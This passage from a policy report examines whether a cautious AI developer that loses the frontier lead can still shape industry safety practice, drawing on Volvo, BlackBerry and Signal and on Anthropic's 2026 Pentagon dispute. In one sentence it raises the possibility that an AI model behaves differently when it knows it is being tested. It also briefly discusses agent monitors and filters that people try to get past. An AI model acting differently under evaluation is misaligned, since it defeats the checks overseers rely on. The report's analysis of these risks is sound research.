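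Anthropic's first policy had a narrow exception of this kind, which the company broadened in October 2024. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Two months later OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

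Anthropic may have made such clauses respectable, but every company faced the same competition and so had its own reason to want one. Even someone with access to the companies' internal discussions would find it hard to tell whether the others copied Anthropic or responded to the same pressure.

The clauses matter most when several companies have them. If three companies each promise strong safeguards unless a competitor has weaker ones, a fourth company with weak safeguards releases all three from their promises. The least careful developer can then set the level of safeguards for everyone, even where the danger depends on more than that one developer's safeguards.

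Anthropic's current policy mostly reverses this. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if other companies do the same or if it has a clear lead. This avoids a broken promise, but two companies with such policies could each wait indefinitely for the other to act.

Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's 2026 changes as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, particularly on pausing, without adding the reports and goals that Anthropic offered in exchange. If a careful company's example can lead others to strengthen their safety practices, it can also lead others to weaken them, and competitors seem likely to find weaker commitments easier to copy.

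Anthropic has pledged to try to match a competitor's better safeguard. This is one of the few written commitments that could let a follower change what a leader does, at least if the safeguard is cheap. Williams and Freund want other companies to make the same pledge.

### Practices that began outside the leading companies

Several of the practices that leaders adopted came from institutes that have no frontier models. METR helped originate the safety framework, and in January 2025 it argued that testing a model just before release was not enough, because models could be dangerous inside the company first. Apollo argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo had its agreement with OpenAI less than two months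 later.

METR's industry-wide assessment is an even clearer case. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company as a whole and combine the results into a public report. By February 2026 it had four participants, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, according to the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR said it had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted.

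Four leading companies accepted an outsider's proposal within about three months. They did so before the attack on Hugging Face, Amodei's essay and the Accord, with no incident on the scale of that attack to push them. It probably helped that METR already had a working relationship with some of them, and that all four could take part at once without any looking worse than the others for refusing or agreeing.

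These successes support the view that influence doesn't require leading, but they are little evidence that a company that has lost the lead will keep its influence. METR can read a company's secrets because it has no model of its own to improve with them. A trailing developer could use those secrets to improve its model, and it competes with the leader for customers.

Examples of leaders adopting a safety practice that began with a trailing developer are much harder to find. Nvidia's alliance for open-source safety tools launched without OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and no frontier company is known to run LawZero's guardrail. The closest example is Goodfire, which sells tools for examining the inside of AI models and does not compete at the frontier. OpenAI is bringing in its staff. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the offer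 down because it thought it could be more valuable independently. But Goodfire is a specialist that leaders want to hire, so its position is rather different from that of a general AI developer with last year's best model.

### How far behind Anthropic was when others followed it

Most of the copying in this history started with Anthropic, which was always at or near the frontier but did not always lead. OpenAI may have imitated Anthropic while ahead of it. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the top public score when Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, and OpenAI was the clear leader when it published a similar framework that December.

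Anthropic took about a year or more to pass GPT-4's score. Progress was slower then, so a one-year lag equaled only about five months of progress at the pace since September 2024. In 2026 the lags were shorter still, and Anthropic was roughly level with OpenAI when Amodei made his pledge in September.

The cases therefore cover a company between level with the leader and the equivalent of about five months behind. They provide almost no evidence about a developer two years behind. Such a company would compete less strongly for researchers and customers, and that competition is supposed to make others adopt its safety practices. Its precautions would also be easier to dismiss, since a leader could reply that they had only worked on weaker models.

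Anthropic also received an unusual amount of attention in those years. Governments invited it to summits, and journalists compared it with OpenAI whenever either company changed a policy. A company might keep some of that attention for a while after losing the lead, because of its history and staff. No AI company with a comparable reputation for safety has yet fallen far enough behind to show how long that attention would last.

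## Safety-branded firms in other industries

Volvo, BlackBerry and Signal are three of the best-known companies that have spent years with a reputation for safety or security and a small or shrinking share of the market. Competitors copied something important from each, though for different reasons and at very different speeds.

### Volvo and the three-point belt

Volvo seems never to have made much more than 1% of the world's cars. Volvo Cars sold 710,042 cars in 2025, 7% fewer than the year before and a little under 1% of the world total.

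In 1958 Volvo hired Nils Bohlin, an engineer who had worked on ejection seats. Few carmakers fitted seat belts then, and those belts had only two anchor points, according to the Swedish Intellectual Property Office's *Life-saving invention*. A lap strap let the head and chest swing forward, while a diagonal strap put the buckle next to the ribs, where it could injure the soft organs. Bohlin combined the two straps and anchored them low beside the seat, so that the belt formed a V pointing at the floor and stayed in place under load. People could fasten it with one hand. There had been an earlier three-point belt, and Volvo Cars' *3-point safety belt from Volvo* describes Bohlin's design as better geometry more than a technical breakthrough.

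Volvo made the three-point seat belt standard in the Nordic countries in 1959 and immediately let every other carmaker use the patent. Customers were skeptical. Before launching the belt in the United States in 1963, Volvo crash-tested all the available belts and found that its own gave the best protection. A company's tests of its own product deserve some suspicion, but American crash data later supported the result.

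Competitors were slow to use the free design. Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, a report for the US road safety regulator NHTSA, writes that Volkswagen made three-point belts standard in 1968, and that Audi, BMW and Mercedes apparently did too. American manufacturers instead fitted a lap belt and a separate shoulder belt, which the first federal rule allowed when it took effect in January 1968. The separate shoulder belt was such a nuisance that only about 15 to 25% of the people who fastened the lap belt also used it. A new rule required a single three-point belt in the front of passenger cars from September 1973, unless the car had automatic protection. By then, 14 years had passed since Volvo introduced the belt in Sweden and ten since it did so in the United States.

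Most Americans still didn't wear the belts. The 1973 rule also required a device that stopped a car from starting until the people in front had buckled up, but drivers hated it and the requirement lasted only 14 months. Belt use was 11% in 1982. It rose to 42% by 1987, as laws that required people to wear belts took effect in 29 states, and reached 91% in 2024, according to Kidd, in *Seat belts*. (The Australian state of Victoria had passed such a law in 1970.)

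Volvo Group's *The three points that saved one million lives* credits the three-point seat belt with saving at least a million lives worldwide. Kidd cites an NHTSA estimate that seat belts of all kinds saved 457,578 lives in the United States from 1968 to 2019.

Volvo can take credit for only some of these lives. Ford and Chrysler had offered lap belts since 1956, and about half the states required belts or anchor points by 1964, so someone else would probably have made a good three-point belt before long. A few years' delay would also have caused fewer American deaths than one might expect, because few people wore belts in the 1970s.

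Volvo's most distinctive contribution may have been evidence that seat belts save lives. In 1967 Bohlin published an analysis of about 28,000 accidents involving Volvos in Sweden. No belted occupant had died in a crash below about 60 miles an hour, while people without belts had died at speeds as low as 12. Only a company that had already sold many cars with the belt could have collected this data, so Volvo's commercial survival did matter here.

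The law probably mattered more than manufacturers' voluntary efforts. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) attributes 63% of the net benefits of all equipment covered by US vehicle safety standards from 1968 to 2019 to the rules, and 37% to manufacturers who installed the equipment voluntarily. NHTSA published this analysis of its own rules, so it may give them too much credit. But some manufacturers probably acted "voluntarily" because they expected a rule, so the 37% may include benefits that the rules caused.

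Energy-absorbing steering columns, which collapse in a crash instead of hitting the driver like a pole, spread in about two years, while Volvo's belt took more than a decade. Volvo had worked on a collapsible column in the late 1950s. General Motors, which sold about half of all American cars, put energy-absorbing columns in all its 1967 models built in the United States or Canada, and so did Chrysler and American Motors. By the 1968 model year every new passenger car had one. NHTSA estimates that the columns cut drivers' deaths in frontal crashes by about 12%. The big manufacturers' example was not the only reason the columns spread so quickly, because the government was about to require them, first in the cars it bought and then in all cars.

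### BlackBerry and the office phone

BlackBerry is more like an AI company that loses the lead, because it once had a large market. The Canadian company Research In Motion launched its first BlackBerry email device in 1999. A server inside the customer's network encrypted each message and only the handset could decrypt it, so neither the phone company nor Research In Motion could read it. The customer's IT staff could require employees to set a password and remotely erase lost devices. Banks, law firms and governments bought BlackBerrys in large numbers.

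Research In Motion sold about 20% of the world's smartphones in 2009, and more than 40% of American smartphone users had a BlackBerry in early 2010. Its share of world sales fell to about 5% by 2012 and was well under 1% by 2016, when the company stopped designing its own phones.

The company, now called BlackBerry, survived by selling software, but its annual revenue fell from about $20 billion to about $500 million. Its QNX operating system runs dashboards and driver-assistance systems in more than 250 million vehicles. BlackBerry therefore still has a role in safety, but in a different industry and with technology it bought in 2010.

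Much of BlackBerry's approach did reach the phones that replaced it. Apple let employers erase iPhones remotely from 2008, added hardware encryption in 2009 and gave IT departments broader controls in 2010. Google added similar features to Android in 2010 and 2011. This was roughly a decade after the first BlackBerry, and no general law required it. Apple and Google wanted to sell phones to businesses, and many IT departments would not approve a phone without the controls they were used to. (Microsoft already offered some of the same features, so BlackBerry should not get all the credit.)

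Apple and Google were able to copy BlackBerry's remote erasing and encryption without adopting its network, which sent customers' traffic through the company's own data centers. A failure in those data centers in October 2011 disrupted service for millions of people over several days.

The timing supports the view that a company has to lead to influence its rivals. Apple and Google caught up on these features while BlackBerry was still the standard phone in American offices. It is hard to name a major security feature that either company took from BlackBerry after its share collapsed. By then they were ahead in some respects. From 2011, Apple's iMessage encrypted messages between ordinary users so that only their devices could read them. Ordinary BlackBerry users' messages relied on a single key shared by all their phones, and court documents revealed in 2016 that Canadian federal police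 had been using it.

### Signal and WhatsApp

Signal, a nonprofit messaging app, has never come close to leading its market. Moxie Marlinspike and Trevor Perrin developed its encryption protocol in 2013. Two phones first establish a shared secret without revealing it to Signal's server. They use it to make a new key for every message and delete each key after use, so somebody who steals the current keys can't read earlier messages. The phones also mix in new secrets as the two people reply to each other, which stops the thief from reading later messages.

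WhatsApp began adding Signal's encryption protocol to its app in 2014, with help from Signal's developers. It finished in April 2016, when it had about a billion users and Signal had a few million at most. Facebook Messenger offered the protocol as an option the same year, Skype followed in 2018, and Google's Messages app began using it in 2020. Signal has since grown to tens of millions of users, but that is only 1 to 3% as many as WhatsApp, which has more than three billion.

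The protocol spread quickly partly because Signal published it and gave away the code. Cryptographers could check it, and those who analyzed it in 2016 found no major flaws in the design. Users also didn't have to do anything extra to encrypt their messages. PGP, an encryption program for email, had been free since 1991 but never became popular, largely because people had to manage their own keys.

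WhatsApp's founders wanted to encrypt messages, although no law required it and several governments didn't want them to. One founder, Brian Acton, later left and put $50 million into the foundation that now runs Signal. Having a few sympathetic people in charge of a market leader may help a small firm more than years of setting a good example.

WhatsApp adopted only part of Signal's approach to privacy. Signal keeps almost no record of who talks to whom. When an American grand jury demanded a user's data in 2016, Signal could supply only the dates the account was created and last connected. WhatsApp kept more of this kind of information, and it did not offer end-to-end encryption for backups until 2021. Messenger, which has the same owner, made end-to-end encryption the default only in December 2023. The owner's advertising business is one possible reason for that delay, and opposition from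 governments and child-safety groups is another.

### When a niche changes an industry

Hockerts and Wüstenhagen (2009), in *Greening Goliaths versus Emerging Davids*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2010, explain how small idealistic firms ("Davids") and large incumbents ("Goliaths") can change an industry between them. They base their account on published cases from organic food, fair trade, green electricity and microfinance, and divide the process into four phases:

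1. Idealists start small firms with very high standards. Most of these firms never leave their niche.
2. A few large companies, usually premium brands, notice the growing demand and add a similar product to their range.
3. More businesslike newcomers, often with professional investors, try to expand the niche.
4. Mass-market companies join in. They cut costs and reach far more people, but they also push standards down.

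Small firms often keep their niche small on purpose, because their most committed supporters object to lower standards and a tiny market doesn't attract competitors who could outspend them. Large companies reach more customers but tend to have lower standards. Kraft, for example, adopted the Rainforest Alliance label, which let it sell ethical coffee without the minimum prices and long-term contracts that fair trade required. The main fair trade organization then began to relax some of its own rules in response to the competition. Hockerts and Wüstenhagen conclude that neither small firms nor large ones would transform an industry alone.

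The evidence for this model is anecdotal, but the history of the seat belt fits it fairly well. A small firm introduced the belt, German brands followed, and American mass-market manufacturers fitted a worse version until the government stopped them. With Signal's protocol, the middle phases didn't happen. A mass-market company adopted it directly but left out some of Signal's other protections.

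BlackBerry doesn't fit the model because it was the dominant incumbent. Apple and Google were new to phones, and they copied what they needed from BlackBerry while taking its customers. A careful AI developer that lost the lead would probably resemble BlackBerry more than Volvo or Signal. It would have a large staff and expensive commitments, and its customers could leave for competitors that had already copied its most popular precautions.

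Under this model, living off a niche may also conflict with influencing the rest of the industry. If customers pay extra for the safest AI models, the company that makes them has a reason to keep its methods secret. The conflict can be avoided, since Volvo gave up control of its seat belt patent and kept its reputation. But a company struggling to survive might be less willing to share.

| | Volvo | BlackBerry | Signal |
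|---|---|---|---|
| **Market position** | About 1% of the world's cars, or less | 20% of smartphone sales in 2009, almost none by 2016 | 1 to 3% of WhatsApp's size |
| **Precaution** | Three-point belt (1959) | Encrypted email and remote control of lost phones (1999) | Encryption protocol (2013) |
| **Main route to competitors** | Free patent, then law | Demand from business customers | Free code and direct help |
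| **Time until the main competitors adopted it** | 14 years in the United States | 9 to 12 years | 3 years |

### Why these precautions spread

All three precautions could be separated from the rest of the product. A Ford with a three-point belt was otherwise the same car, and WhatsApp looked much the same after it added encryption. Copying the precautions also cost little compared with developing a car, a phone or a messaging service, and Volvo and Signal lowered that cost further by giving their designs away.

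Outsiders could check whether the precautions worked. An engineer can put a belt on a test sled, an IT manager can try to erase a phone, and a cryptographer can study a protocol. (It is harder to confirm that WhatsApp has implemented the protocol faithfully, since its own code is not public.)

Legal requirements were decisive for seat belts but not for phone security or private messaging, where business customers and WhatsApp's founders did some of what regulators did for cars. They could do this partly because these features benefit the person or company that uses them. Drivers also benefit from seat belts, but most didn't wear them until the law required it.

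AI companies have copied one another's safety documents faster than this, but a document is easier to adopt than a safeguard. Even the fastest case in the table took three years, which is a long time in AI. At the recent rate of progress, the leading models would advance about twice as far in that time as they did from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The most dangerous AI failures would mostly harm people who never bought the product. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue that companies tend to invest too little in preventing such harm. They add that customers can't directly judge how safe a complex AI model is, just as passengers can't judge the software in an airplane. A bank that buys an AI model gains very little from a safeguard against biological weapons and may lose something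 if the safeguard blocks a harmless request. Customer pressure, which made phones more secure, therefore can't be relied on to spread the precautions that matter most for catastrophic risk.

Partial adoption also works much better for seat belts than for safeguards against AI misuse. A seat belt protects its wearer whether or not people in other cars wear theirs, so each additional wearer makes the roads a bit safer. A safeguard meant to keep AI models from helping terrorists does much less good while even one capable model lacks it.

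About half the people aged 13 and over who died in passenger vehicles in 2023 were not wearing seat belts, although only 9% of people don't wear them. Kidd reports that a belt lowers the risk of death by 45% for people in the front of a car and by 60% in an SUV, van or pickup. If people who don't wear belts differed from everyone else only in that respect, they would make up about 15 to 20% of deaths. Part of the difference is that fewer people wear belts at night or in the back seat than in daytime surveys of the front seat. People who don't wear belts also tend to take more risks. Similarly, the AI companies that are slowest to adopt a safeguard may well be the ones that need it most.

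Training methods are also harder to transfer between AI models than seat belts are between cars. A method that makes one company's model more honest may do little for a model with different training data. Some car safety features had a milder version of this problem. Full-sized vans had nearly vertical steering columns, which could not easily collapse in the right direction, so manufacturers had to change the vans' design before they could meet the rule. The manufacturers could at least see why the column didn't fit, whereas AI researchers often can't tell in advance whether a training method will work on a new model, and may struggle to tell afterward.

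### Learning from crashes

Regulators measured how well seat belts work by counting deaths. Simple comparisons were misleading because people who wear belts tend to drive more carefully and have milder crashes. Early estimates of the reduction in deaths or serious injuries ranged from 35% to 78%. Kahane describes a better method, which compares the driver and the front passenger in the same car.

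He used American crashes from 1975 to 1985 in which at least one of the two died. The cars were from before the 1974 model year, so most had lap belts.

| | Drivers killed | Passengers killed | Drivers killed per passenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither wore a belt | 18,990 | 20,707 | 0.917 |
| Only the driver wore a lap belt | 177 | 274 | 0.646 |

The unbelted passenger serves as a measure of how bad the crashes were. Compared with that passenger, drivers did better when they wore a belt, and the size of the improvement gives the belt's effect on the risk of death:

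*1 − (0.646 ÷ 0.917) = 30%*

Regulators used findings like this to correct their mistakes over several decades. Lap belts in back seats turned out to have no overall benefit in frontal crashes, because abdominal injuries offset the lives they saved. NHTSA required shoulder belts there from December 1989. Early airbags endangered small children in the front seat, so in 1997 NHTSA relaxed a test to let manufacturers install gentler ones. These corrections came only after deaths had revealed the problems, but they made driving safer for everyone else.

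An AI catastrophe might be existential, in which case nobody could improve the safeguards afterwards. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes existential disasters, after which humanity could never recover its full potential, from those it could recover from, even if they affected a tenth of the world's population.

AI companies can learn from smaller incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, but they have far fewer of these than NHTSA had crashes to study. The lessons may also go out of date sooner, because a new AI model may fail in ways its predecessor could not, while the forces on a driver in a crash were the same in 1985 as in 1975.

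Tests can make up for some of the missing experience. Volvo launched its belt in the United States without waiting for thousands of deaths there. But an AI model, unlike a crash-test dummy, might behave differently because it is being tested. A careful developer is therefore less likely than Volvo was to produce evidence as convincing as Bohlin's data on 28,000 accidents, especially about the most serious risks.

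### Which AI precautions resemble the belt

Some AI precautions meet most of the conditions that helped the belt to spread, and others meet almost none.

| Precaution | Separable from the model? | Cheap for a competitor to use? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging and auditing computing power | Yes | Yes | Yes, with access to the records |
| Filters that block help with weapons | Mostly | Fairly | Partly, by trying to get past them |
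| Stronger protection against theft of model weights | Yes | Not at the highest level | Partly |
| Monitors that check an AI agent's actions | Yes | Only if a cheap monitor is good enough | Partly |
| Training a model to be honest | No | Sometimes | Not reliably |
| Delaying or withholding a dangerous model | Yes | No | Yes for public releases; otherwise only with inside access |

Logging the use of computing power is probably the closest match to the seat belt, because it works in much the same way whatever model a company trains. But logging does not make any model safer by itself, so in that respect it is less like the belt than like the crash records that regulators needed.

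Filters work more like the seat belt. A filter reads a user's request or the model's answer and can block it without any change to the model. A developer that has lost the lead could build a good one and give it away. However, people who want to make a weapon will keep looking for ways around it, so somebody has to keep improving it. Encryption also has determined opponents, but cryptographers have decades of mathematics to help them judge whether a protocol will hold, and nobody has anything comparable for AI filters. And if a company releases its model's weights, anyone can run the model without the filter and put other people at risk, whereas a driver who removes his seat belt mainly endangers himself.

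A company that has fallen behind can supply the whole industry with monitors for AI agents only while an old, inexpensive monitor is good enough. That becomes less likely as the agents improve, so the comparison with the seat belt weakens.

Training methods are technically the least like the seat belt, but they can spread if they make the product better, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did. A method that only prevented a rare catastrophe would not have that advantage. Competitors would have to trust the inventor's claim that it worked, or repeat expensive experiments on their own models.

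Delaying a dangerous model takes no special technology, so any company could do it, but a company that does it alone falls behind. Volvo took a similar step in 2020, when it began limiting the top speed of its new cars to 180 kilometers an hour (about 112 miles an hour). Renault announced the same limit in 2021, but BMW, Mercedes and Audi went on selling faster cars. Volvo gave up little, since hardly any country lets people drive that fast. An AI company that holds back its best model gives up much more, so its competitors have even less reason to follow.

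## What trusted niches give a developer besides revenue

Volvo's customers paid for a safer car partly to protect themselves in a crash. Businesses and governments that choose an AI supplier they trust also pay mostly for their own protection. Serving them can keep a careful developer in business after it loses the lead, but they won't necessarily pay for work on catastrophic risk.

### What trusted customers pay for

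Suppliers' offers are a biased guide to what these customers want, since most descriptions of the offers come from advertising. They are still informative, because audits and legal guarantees cost money and a supplier has little reason to offer them unless they win sales. The table's examples come from IBM, which makes a family of fairly small language models called Granite, and Aleph Alpha, a German company. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes Aleph Alpha as a developer of custom models for highly regulated industries, with many public bodies among its customers.

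| What the customer gets | Example | Whom it mainly protects | Likely effect on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Aleph Alpha develops tests of whether a model works as expected | The customer | Small |
| Control of data | Aleph Alpha hosts its models entirely in Europe | The customer and the people in its records | None, or harmful if nobody can see misuse |
| Legal cover | IBM protects some Granite customers against intellectual property claims | The customer | None |
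| Auditability | IBM paid for an outside audit of its AI development | The customer and its regulators | Some, if auditors examine dangerous capabilities |
| Filters | IBM offers models that screen requests and answers | The customer and its users | Some |

After the audit, Granite was certified under ISO 42001, a standard for how companies manage AI development. IBM also signs each Granite 4.0 model file cryptographically, so customers can tell whether a copy has been altered. These are sensible precautions, but a company could take all of them and still build a model that helps people make a pathogen.

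The filters come closer to preventing serious misuse. ITPro's *IBM just launched powerful new open source AI models* lists what IBM's Granite Guardian models look for, including violence, hate, social bias and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The models also check whether an answer is relevant and consistent with the documents it draws on. Most of this protects a business from embarrassment or a lawsuit.

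Customers' control of their data can work against safety. When a customer runs a model on its own servers, its secrets stay hidden from the supplier, but so does any attempt to use the model to plan an attack. Anthropic accepted this trade-off with Claude Gov, its version of Claude for national security agencies. A monitor gives each request a risk score, but it can't block requests, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

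This detail comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a rare account of how a government chooses an AI supplier. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support top-secret work. Claude also had to pass some of the government's strictest cloud security reviews, and the military and its cloud providers test each new model on prompts that resemble real tasks. These checks protect the government's secrets and establish that the product works.

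Customers also want a supplier that won't get them into trouble. When the government declared Anthropic a security risk in February 2026, more than a hundred business customers contacted the company with what it described as fear, confusion and doubt, even though Claude had not become any less safe. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

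Some of what customers want also helps prevent a catastrophe. A bank that wants an AI agent to stay within its instructions helps pay for research on controlling agents, and a government that fears spies will pay for better protection of model weights. A careful developer could make quite a good business of meeting these needs. But it would have to fund safeguards against biological weapons, or a delay in releasing a dangerous model, mostly with profits from other work.

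### Cohere, Aleph Alpha and IBM

Cohere, based in Toronto, is probably the best example of an AI developer that competes on trust and has never had the most capable model. It has trained its own general-purpose models since 2019 and sells businesses tools for analyzing data and running AI agents. In April 2026 it announced that it would take over Aleph Alpha. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, promised customers "uncompromising control over their AI stack", according to The Logic.

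Cohere and Aleph Alpha sell what they call "sovereign AI", systems that a country or business can run without depending on American or Chinese suppliers. Fortune (2026) describes the deal as part of a wider effort by middle powers such as Canada, France and Germany to build alternatives. The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha* put the combined company's value at about $20 billion. The Schwarz Group, the German retailer that owns Lidl, was investing $600 million and providing the cloud infrastructure.

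Aleph Alpha stopped competing to build large general-purpose models in mid-2024. It kept customers such as Deutsche Bank, SAP and Bosch, according to ITPro's *Cohere's Aleph Alpha merger could create a transatlantic sovereign AI powerhouse*, and it still makes specialized models. Its shareholders were reportedly due to get 10% of the company formed by the merger with Cohere, a stake that would be worth roughly $2 billion. Leaving the race did not ruin Aleph Alpha, but the company did not stay independent for much more than two years afterward.

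IBM once had some of the world's most famous AI systems, including Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, and Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. But it has never led in large language models. IBM says it designed Granite 4.0 for efficiency instead of trying to match its rivals' trillion-parameter models. Granite 4.2, released in August 2026, comes in three sizes, the largest of which has 30 billion parameters, according to Enterprise DNA (2026).

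None of these companies is mainly known for preventing catastrophes. Their models add little to catastrophic risk, probably because they are weaker than the leaders' models and not because the companies take unusual precautions. The companies show that the niche can support a large business, but they are poor evidence of what a company like Anthropic would do in it.

It is hard to identify a safety practice that the leaders copied from any of the three developers. Anthropic announced its own ISO 42001 certificate in January 2025, months before IBM announced one for its Granite models. Cohere and IBM were among the 16 companies that promised safety frameworks in Seoul, and all three developers signed the EU's code of practice, but governments had organized both efforts.

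They have had more success with lawmakers, though most people worried about catastrophic risk would not like what they lobbied for. While the EU was negotiating its AI Act in 2023, Aleph Alpha and the French developer Mistral lobbied against strict rules for foundation models, the large general models on which other products are built. That November, Germany, France and Italy proposed that developers of these models regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The final law included binding rules anyway, but two developers well behind OpenAI had come close to weakening it substantially.

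IBM also got to address lawmakers directly. In May 2023 the US Senate invited one of its executives, Christina Montgomery, to testify beside Sam Altman. Altman suggested licensing the most powerful models, while Montgomery wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself. Her approach suited IBM, which sold AI for business and had no frontier model.

A developer can evidently influence the law without leading. But these companies asked for rules that suited their business, and a careful developer that came to depend on the same customers might want the same rules.

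### What Anthropic refused the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the clearest case of a careful developer refusing a customer in its trusted niche. American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic was initially the only company with an AI model on the military's classified networks, according to the Miami Herald.

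The company had already loosened its usual rules for these customers. They could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and even for offensive cyber operations. In the fall of 2025 the department asked it to drop the remaining limits and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two:

- **Lethal autonomous warfare.** Anthropic thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for this, given what a mistake could cost.
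- **Mass surveillance of Americans.** Anthropic argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address.

Civil liberties groups supported the second argument. In a brief to the appeals court, the ACLU (2026) and the Center for Democracy & Technology argued that existing law does not adequately protect people from AI analysis of the huge collections of data that agencies already hold. If they are right, a promise to use AI only lawfully does not adequately protect people from that analysis either.

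On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that he had "many other vendors" that had never raised such concerns. He gave them three days to agree. If they refused, he would either declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it, as a company essential to national security, to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats seem hard to reconcile. Anthropic refused on February 26.

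The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth said that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defense. He made the formal supply-chain designation on March 3. The next morning, a senior official in his department sent Anthropic new contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

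Spread evenly over two years, the $200 million contract comes to $25 million a quarter, about half a percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first quarter of 2026. But the company told the court that the government's measures, if they stood in full, could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, many times the value of the contract. Anthropic could risk that loss by refusing the government because most of its customers were outside government. A developer that had retreated into a niche of government customers probably could not have.

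### Who took the work

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on February 27. It said its red lines included the two that Anthropic had refused to drop, and it published part of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|---|
| **Surveillance** | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased personal data, "consistent with applicable laws" |
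| **Autonomous weapons** | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
| **Enforcement** | By contract only; Anthropic can't see how the military uses Claude | By contract, and by filters that OpenAI runs in the cloud, with cleared staff involved |

OpenAI's weapons clause is weaker than Anthropic's because it applies only where another rule already requires human control. OpenAI answers that its contract refers to the laws and policies of early 2026, so later changes would not loosen the limits. It also argues that fully autonomous weapons need a model running on the device, which its cloud-only agreement rules out. That argument seems right for a drone that has lost its radio link, but less convincing for a weapon that stays connected.

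OpenAI may have the better terms for enforcement. It can update its filters and check whether the military breaks the rules, while Anthropic had to rely on the military to keep its word. How well this works depends on whether OpenAI would shut off a military customer that broke the rules. OpenAI has said it could end the contract but doesn't expect to need to.

By May 1 the department had agreements covering its classified networks with eight companies. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX, Reflection and Oracle. The department said the companies it announced that morning had accepted "any lawful use", the standard Anthropic had resisted. A Reuters report carried by Hiru News gave Google's terms as "any lawful government purpose".

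Outsiders can't compare most of these contracts with OpenAI's. In July the Office of Senator Warren (2026) complained that the department had released "no meaningful information" about contractual limits on misuse. OpenAI had asked the government to offer every AI company the same terms it got, but it is unclear how many received or wanted them.

### The state of the litigation

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two laws, and the courts disagreed. The California court ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process. It set aside the designation under the first law, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a military system. The judge stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic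 blacklist*, 2026).

On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law, from 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority accepted that Anthropic had good intentions, but thought the law covers anyone who might manipulate a product so that it stops working for the government. Whether a company poses such a risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic has no remote switch, but it shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version. The majority also found that the department had acted because of the refused contract term, not because of Anthropic's advocacy for regulation.

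Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, not at a supplier that openly enforces its own restrictions. She pointed out that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the government's demands and being treated as a national security threat. The ruling matters to other careful developers mostly because, if it stands, any supplier that refuses a military use risks the same treatment.

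In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), who supports the government, reasonably argues that a military can't plan properly if an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. That is a good reason for the military to buy from somebody else, which Anthropic had repeatedly offered to make easier, but a much weaker reason to stop other companies from buying Claude.

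On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree. The full court has reversed smaller panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The second designation remains in force in the meantime.

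### Whether the refusal changed what the military got

The refusal seems mostly to have changed who supplied the military. By June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models and would no longer depend on a single provider (Fortune (2026)). Being the only model on classified networks ended up weakening Anthropic's bargaining power, because the department found eight suppliers.

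Anthropic's refusal may have improved the terms of one replacement contract. OpenAI added the sentence about purchased personal data on March 2, three days after its original agreement, and said that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate contract. Anthropic's public stand had by then made surveillance a prominent issue, and OpenAI said it wanted to calm the conflict between the department and AI companies. OpenAI plausibly got this language partly because Anthropic had insisted on something similar. But OpenAI already had its own red line on surveillance, so it might have asked for the change anyway.

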